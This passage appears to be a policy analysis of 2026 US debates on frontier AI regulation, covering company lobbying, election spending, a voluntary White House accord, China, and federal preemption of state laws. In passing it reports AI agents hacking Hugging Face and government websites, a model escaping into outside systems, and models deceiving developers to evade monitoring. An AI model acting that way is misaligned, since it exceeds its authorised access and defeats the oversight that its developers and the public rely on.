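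Anthropic also appeared to break a promise. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and so did not meet Anthropic's condition.

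Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the language was for discussion and that the company was revising it. He said the damage threshold came from California law. He also pointed to two additions prompted by the summer's incidents, which thezvi reprinted. One would let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, and the other would require developers to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems. Both provisions would have mattered in the Hugging Face case.

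The draft only partly fits Sacks's theory. A company trying to burden its rivals would want a regulator with real power over them, but Anthropic proposed weak powers over everyone. Replacing stricter state laws with a mild federal one would also be a form of capture, though closer to the kind Greer and Hawley fear. Anthropic also had a less cynical reason to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock acknowledged that a hostile president could abuse emergency powers.

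### What Amodei asked for six weeks later

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI, with a much stronger plan. The table compares this plan with Anthropic's proposals from earlier in the year.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | An agency could block or withdraw one that posed unacceptable risk | A judge, for an imminent catastrophe | The government could block training, internal use or release for unacceptable risk, under a defined process |
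| Evaluators | At least one independent evaluator per company | Registered with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators working inside companies |
| State laws | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |
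| Pace | No waiting period reported | No waiting period reported | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next |

The November plan would also require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. This answers one part of Sacks's complaint, his accusation that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability.

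Bullock liked the essay but didn't trust it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which was its own and did none of the sensible things Amodei described. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make the plan one of his top priorities. Senators could test Bullock's prediction and Amodei's promise by writing the November terms into a bill and asking Anthropic to publicly endorse it.

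### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has moved in the same direction, but less consistently. Sam Altman proposed licenses in 2023, then called government approval disastrous in 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors a federal system would need.

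In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Most of that would require a law, but the published accounts don't identify a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports.

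### Where the money went

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both totals were company records. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, though it counts lobbying costs by a different method. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The filings list the subjects lobbyists raised but not always which side they took, so a larger total doesn't show whether a company wanted stronger or weaker rules.

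Election spending is easier to interpret because two rival networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) are involved. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the funding figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

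| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light-touch federal rules |
| Funding | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winners among candidates for Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

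Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Bores lost a Democratic House primary in New York, the networks' most expensive race, after Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

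Anthropic's money went to candidates who might regulate it. That counts against its warnings being only advertising, but a company seeking favorable regulation might spend the same way. Its lobbying in 2025 is better evidence of sincerity. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company angered White House officials by lobbying against overriding state AI laws.

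OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, then dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the network, though the AI companies stress that the political groups are independent. Brockman donated his own money, so the donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wants. But senators could fairly ask him why he funded opponents of strict regulation in the same year he warned that superintelligence might be beyond human control.

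Anthropic's record fits both sincere concern and self-interest. The company took political risks to support regulation, then drafted a bill that would have made it hard for the government to stop Anthropic. People who truly fear a technology can also believe they are the right ones to build it, and so resist giving anyone else the power to stop them.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Senators can learn a lot from evidence that others can check, without deciding whom to trust. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, confirmed that it happened. In September, the evaluation group Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked US and Australian government websites. Transluce has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it isn't fully independent, but the governments can check its findings against their own server logs. After Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude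 models had found a new attack on recent encryption standards, cryptographers set up an emergency review group. Outside experts can check the mathematics, though the attack needs too much computing power to be practical.

The government also has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the center and now works at Transluce, told AP that the companies wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators, not get more oversight from the center. METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Congress could avoid this problem by paying government testers, or by having an agency assign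 evaluators and collect their fees from the companies.

Senators who distrust companies like Anthropic have good reason to want such tests, because they can't rely on what the companies say. But even good tests can't establish the odds of human extinction.

Internal documents would be better evidence than essays of what the companies privately believe. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. A Senate committee could subpoena the safety assessments and messages behind that report, most of which presumably weren't written to impress investors or Congress.

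## Are voluntary commitments enough, and would binding law help China?

Trump has responded to the warnings mainly by asking AI companies for promises. In 2026 his administration set up a voluntary review of new models and then a voluntary safety accord. A senator who opposes a binding law can now argue that the companies have already agreed to much of what it would require, and that anything stricter would make the United States lose its lead over China.

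### The August review

On June 2, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but the White House canceled the signing over worries about innovation and competition with China. Officials revived the idea because they were alarmed by how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds security flaws. The final order says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

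The order mostly concerns hacking. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that the order gave three agencies 60 days to decide which models pose enough of a cybersecurity risk to qualify. The administration finished the framework by early August but was still keeping it secret in mid-September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive," but praise from a company that took part doesn't show that the testing was hard.

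### Four layers on one page

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
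- An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The board committee might have made the most difference at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. A safety team that reports to independent directors can take such warnings directly to them, though the directors would still have to act on them.

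The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who look for different things.

On December 3, the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31 they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of the reported deadlines is for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all before any outsider had examined a model.

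### If a company doesn't comply

When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. A company that never hired an auditor would therefore face embarrassment only if someone found out. Trump created the task force after the signing, but in early October El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcement. The December announcement also reported no penalties.

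A company that lied about its compliance could be in more trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims to consumers, and securities law forbids misleading investors, which matters more to Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that honestly reported a weak audit would probably be safe.

The government also has informal leverage. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its best models, and companies may keep their promises to avoid the same treatment. But officials can use this pressure for reasons unrelated to safety, and it does little to reassure a company that has fallen out with the president.

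Voluntary commitments cover only the companies that sign them. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A statute would cover every company that met its definition.

### Are promises faster than a law?

Executives signed the accord quickly, 17 days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and its first deadlines fall three months later. By the time they signed, the testing bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had spent a year in committee.

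Promises are also easier to revise. The signatories said they would meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, whereas Congress might take years to amend a law. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* makes a similar case for the guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes with industry. NIST revises this guidance continually, and companies are usually eager to adopt it even though it is voluntary.

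Thom Tillis, who had wanted companies to go first, saw the White House meeting as "getting the process started." He suggested that companies might eventually certify their compliance, as manufacturers do with international quality standards. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, pointed to finance, where regulators and firms developed risk models together, according to El Cronista. His example supports a statute more than it supports voluntary commitments, because financial regulators can punish firms that don't cooperate.

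Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster." Brian Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximize the value of their shares instead. Anthropic's leaked prospectus had just set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so a delay for safety could be extremely expensive. But Altman said that same week that OpenAI would postpone selling shares until it could "make confident safety decisions," which is some evidence against Schatz's view.

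Maria Cantwell rejected "self-certification" at a July hearing, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told her that no other field answers massive safety and security concerns with paperwork, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

A law can also be flexible if Congress imposes a duty and lets an agency update the details, as Mark Warner's bill would do. Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass it on the day of the accord, and Ted Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to its safety board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges." Any law that adapts easily is open to this complaint, because it has to leave a lot to officials.

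| | August review | September accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None promised | At least 45 days |
| Who checks | Federal agencies | Company team, outside auditor, board committee | An AI Safety Board that sets technical standards |
| Incident reports to government | None reported | None promised | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
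| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | Standards are enforceable; no penalty amount reported |

By February, senators should know whether the companies met their first deadlines, but hiring an auditor is an easier test than fixing an expensive fault that the auditor finds. The case for voluntary commitments will look much stronger if a company delays a profitable release because of such a fault, and weaker if outsiders keep discovering break-ins before the signatories report them. A winter with no reported break-ins would prove little, because some of the organizations that AI agents targeted in the summer never noticed. The Senate could learn more by asking for the audit reports and subpoenaing them if a company refused.

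### The China argument

Opponents of a statute also say it would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that losing the race would be "a threat to every single American," The Straits Times reported. Trump, who had called the danger from AI a hoax, said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On September 29, Cruz described the contest as both economic and ideological.

This argument works only if rules would slow American developers, Chinese developers would keep going, the gap would close as a result, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the rules would reduce.

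### How much would rules slow American companies?

The White House told Congress in 2026 that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine the country's ability to lead, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*. This is a complaint about having many different rules, and one federal standard could answer it. Press accounts of the dispute don't report what any developer has spent complying with state law.

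States have already passed laws requiring safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Any resulting slowdown in AI progress is hard to see. Amodei says progress sped up in the summer of 2026, but AI was doing a growing share of the research, which could have hidden a modest slowdown from the laws. Mandatory testing might also slow companies more than these laws do. Companies could show the laws' effect by giving Congress their compliance budgets and the number of days each rule delayed a release.

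The accord makes it harder to argue both that voluntary commitments are enough and that binding law would help China. Companies that keep their promises will already be paying for controls, safety teams and auditors. A law requiring the same measures would add the cost of penalties and lawsuits, but most of the work would be the same. If those measures are too expensive to require, it is hard to see how companies can afford them voluntarily.

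The effect on America's lead also depends on how a rule is designed. Suppose American models are six months, or 180 days, ahead of China's. A 45-day review before each release would cut the lead to 135 days, and it would stay there, because companies could work on the next model while officials examined the last one. But if companies had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help build its successor, the delays would add up. After three generations, the 180-day lead would be gone if China kept its old pace. Johnson's warning is much more persuasive against that kind of rule than against Warner's.

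### Would China keep going?

China regulates AI too. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) notes that China has its own testing and registration rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China had a process for governing model releases before the Trump administration adopted one. Chinese developers have been catching up despite these rules. But much of what Chinese officials look for is political content, so the rules don't show that Beijing would accept a delay to prevent a loss of control.

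Chinese leaders do talk about that danger. In September, the country's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and an American official told the newspaper that the warning reflected private thinking inside the Chinese government. President Xi Jinping had raised the loss of control over technology in a July speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought it "a huge leap" to conclude from such worries that China would want a negotiated solution, especially while it was behind.

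Past talks support his caution. When American officials raised the risk of runaway AI at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap."

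China might still slow down without choosing to. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. China called the charge groundless. If the agencies are right, slower progress in America would leave the Chinese companies with less to copy. A law requiring developers to protect their models from theft and copying could even widen the American lead. Warner's bill includes security controls that might help protect them.

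### How large is the lead, and what is it worth?

In September, the Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described China as "slightly behind" at the cutting edge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought China appeared to be falling behind. Neither description gives the size of the gap, which a senator needs to know to judge whether a 45-day review is trivial or disastrous.

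Evaluators could measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving both the same private tests and counting the days between an American score and the first Chinese model to match it. Doing this before and after a new rule took effect would give Congress some evidence of whether the rule had shrunk the American lead. Congress would still have to allow for other causes, such as China's access to chips. The best American models may also be unreleased, so tests of released models could understate the lead.

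The value of the lead is mostly a matter of judgment. Anthropic's Sarah Heck said, "You cannot do safety from second place," and Amodei believes a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk and advised Bernie Sanders on his bill, sees recursive self-improvement as the most likely point of no return. The lead would matter little if nobody could control the resulting AI.

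Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 22%. Opposing it makes sense only if a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone could reasonably believe that if the catastrophe is a costly cyberattack, but it is much harder to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction. The argument about China therefore depends partly on the argument about superintelligence.

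### Rules without losing the race

John Thune and Warner both agree that the United States should stay ahead and think it can do so with safety rules in place. Thune thinks a law limited to the most serious risks would not harm the American position. Warner argued in September that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

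Warner's 45-day review fits that claim fairly well. Thune's draft is harder to assess because a long court case over a blocked model could use up much of a six-month lead. A company can also lose time without any law, as OpenAI did when the Hugging Face breach forced it to pause training.

### Talking to Beijing

On September 23, Chris Van Hollen led 16 other Democratic senators, including Cantwell, in asking Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi at their summit that week. Their letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, asked for common standards on testing, human control of autonomous systems and technology to verify that both sides complied. IANS reports that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, and that they didn't want talks to delay safeguards at home.

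Two days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Little of this can be attributed to the letter, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already described a proposed notification system on September 20. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each country would tell the other.

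Cantwell proposed a similar channel on October 7, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Her version has a clearer purpose. The two governments would use it when an AI incident or a failure of control "could threaten either country or international security," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it would not slow anyone's research, so it doesn't answer the argument that China will keep developing AI.

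Senators don't divide neatly by party over talks with China. In May, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them in the hope of "some kind of international agreement," according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Blumenthal, who wants compulsory testing at home, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared that talks would lead to intellectual property theft.

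Trump and Xi met again on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 agreement to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits how fast companies may develop AI. Van Hollen could show that Beijing would accept such a limit only if China agreed to a major concession that Americans could check, such as inspections of its large data centers. The United States would almost certainly have to allow inspections of its own data centers too.

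## Should a federal rule override state AI laws?

Senators who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that safety rules needn't help China, still have to decide whether a federal rule should replace the laws states have already passed. Many supporters of a federal rule want it to, but many people who fear a catastrophe refuse to give up state protections for a federal law that might be weaker. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers still hadn't settled the question.

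### The freeze that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still have passed such laws but would have had little reason to.

Republicans put the freeze on state AI laws in Trump's main budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Ted Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband grants to fit the rules for budget bills. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, according to Inside Privacy, but the change gave opponents a new argument. They warned that states could lose money from the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just from the $500 million meant for AI, according to Axios (2025).

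Marsha Blackburn, the most vocal Republican opponent, agreed with Cruz on June 29 to cut the freeze to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden."

The Institute for Law & AI explained how that condition could undermine protection for the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law that protects people's voices from imitation. AI companies bear nearly all of that law's burden, so a court could easily find the burden disproportionate. A comma's placement also suggested that the condition applied to every law on the exempt list. The compromise would therefore probably have failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* reprints this analysis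 alongside objections from unions, songwriters and children's groups.

Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell on an amendment to remove the freeze. The Senate adopted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis cast the only no vote, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), so Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The count therefore overstates how many senators opposed overriding state law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the freeze failed because of how its sponsors had shaped it to fit the budget rules.

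Superintelligence had little to do with the vote. Cantwell's summary of the threatened state laws covers deepfakes, discrimination, rent-setting software and political ads, but no law about an AI catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their laws on frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell defending state action on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Many of them wanted to protect states' powers. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closer to the subject. According to The Spokesman-Review, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. That uncertainty is a good reason not to freeze the law for a decade, regardless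 of one's views on the risk of extinction.

### Pressure without a statute

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried to attach an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. John Thune called the idea "controversial" and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights," according to Fox News. Particle.news' *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill* reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise eventually said the bill would not include the override because there was no consensus.

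Trump then acted alone. A president can't repeal a state law, but he can sue a state or withhold money from it. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funds to states whose AI laws were "onerous." Cantwell supported a national framework but objected that the order threatened states for protecting their residents and offered nothing to replace those protections, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025).

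States sometimes backed down before any court ruled. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, the White House wrote to the state senate's leader to oppose a frontier AI bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Other pressures may have contributed to the outcome in both states.

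In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Senator Cantwell responded that she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works," but did not endorse the White House's terms. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) noted that Republicans would need at least seven Democratic senators to pass a federal standard.

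Blackburn released her own draft rulebook that month. It would override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This is consistent with her 2025 vote if she objected to the freeze mainly because it blocked state protections without replacing them.

### What the frontier laws require

By the fall of 2026, the argument had moved to three state laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).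 A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write an override that would avoid the objections raised in 2025. They published a 269-page draft in June 2026, then moved its rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. The act would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review.

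In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

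These exceptions answered many of the complaints from children's groups and artists, but the narrower override applied to the laws that people worried about catastrophe wanted to keep. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its override. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts." Another safety group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

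On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte had promoted the original bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road," according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), and the bill's summary said it would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would leave some of those state rules in place.

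### A floor or a ceiling

Trahan's revision would make the federal law a minimum that states may exceed. The July version came closer to barring states from going further than the federal law.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days. If the federal rule were a floor, it would replace California's 15-day limit, but New York could keep its stricter 72-hour limit. If it were a ceiling, New York's limit would also become seven days.

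A ceiling makes the most sense for dangers that cross state lines. A model that can help someone design a virus is as dangerous in Ohio as in California, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons laboratories that no state has. Under a floor, the strictest state could in effect set the national rule, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, and people elsewhere would have no say in electing that state's legislature. A ceiling also gives Congress something to offer companies that would otherwise fight compulsory audits.

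The industry's usual figures are less persuasive here. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three laws aimed at a few very large developers.

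CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned in December that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. His example was a set of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they may keep to do so. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the strictest rule. It can do so with different deadlines for reporting incidents, because a report made within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and small businesses don't train frontier models.

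The case for a federal floor is that Congress might set the standard too low and then fail to raise it. Sam Altman asked senators for licensing in May 2023, and since then three states have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has passed none. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported that under the June draft, states could not have required companies to test models before release. If that was a mistake, only Congress could have fixed it before the override expired.

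Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes the override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An override that began in early 2027 would last until early 2030. If companies automate AI research by the end of 2028, which Daniel Kokotajlo considers about as likely as not, the states would have lost their power when they badly needed it.

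Supporters of a floor also worry that an administration hostile to regulation would not enforce a federal law. The June draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards even if the federal government didn't, but it didn't let them strengthen a weak standard.

A federal floor requires someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective," which is difficult when each law is stricter in a different respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, counted some safety incidents even when nobody was harmed. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which the state laws covered. Congress could reduce litigation over this question by having courts compare individual requirements rather than whole laws, though companies would then have to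 follow a mix of federal and state rules.

### Cantwell's condition

The draft from Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would stop states from enforcing laws on some of the risks it covers. Roll Call reported in September that Cantwell opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak. She might therefore accept one in return for a strong law.

Cantwell's October framework, which includes audits before release, gives some idea of what she would consider strong federal standards. They would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants any federal law to be "a unifying, preemptive statute" and criticized the framework for not addressing the patchwork of state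 laws. Leaving that issue out allows Cantwell to negotiate later over whether federal law should override state laws.

The Thune draft would only partly meet her condition. It would let the government block an unsafe model, a stronger power than a right to receive reports. But press accounts of the draft mention no duty to report incidents, which California already imposes and New York soon will. If the override removed those state duties without replacing them, officials could have the power to stop a dangerous model but be less likely to hear about it.

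| | State rules it would displace | Federal duties in their place | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 freeze | Most laws regulating AI | None | Ten years; five in the failed compromise |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Duties on the same subjects | Three years unless renewed |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker rules | The same, with more on incidents and self-improvement | Not reported |
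| Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Rules on some of the same catastrophic risks | Duty of care, government testing, power to block a model | Not reported |

According to Stan, the main dispute in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests, so the override was probably not the only obstacle. Even if senators agreed on that, they would still have to settle the override.

### Whose votes depend on it

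Cantwell's position will matter more in January, when she is likely to become Commerce chair and could refuse to take up a bill with a weak standard. Cruz is on the opposite side. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that overriding state laws was at the top of his AI agenda, even though he acknowledged that AI had "very real downside risks." Klobuchar voted in 2025 to strike the freeze and is now helping to write a narrower override, so she seems willing to trade some state authority for federal testing.

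Josh Hawley and Rand Paul both opposed the 2025 freeze and might accept a floor more readily than Cruz would. Hawley already wants mandatory federal testing. Paul is much less likely to vote for a floor, because he has argued that Congress doesn't yet understand AI well enough to regulate it.

Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so a bill that all of them support needs four Republican votes to end a filibuster. If a federal rule barring stricter state laws lost ten Democratic votes, its sponsors would need 14 Republicans. A federal minimum that states could exceed could keep every Democratic vote, but Hawley and Paul would supply only two of the four Republican votes even if both agreed.

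## What the warnings have changed in Congress since September 2026

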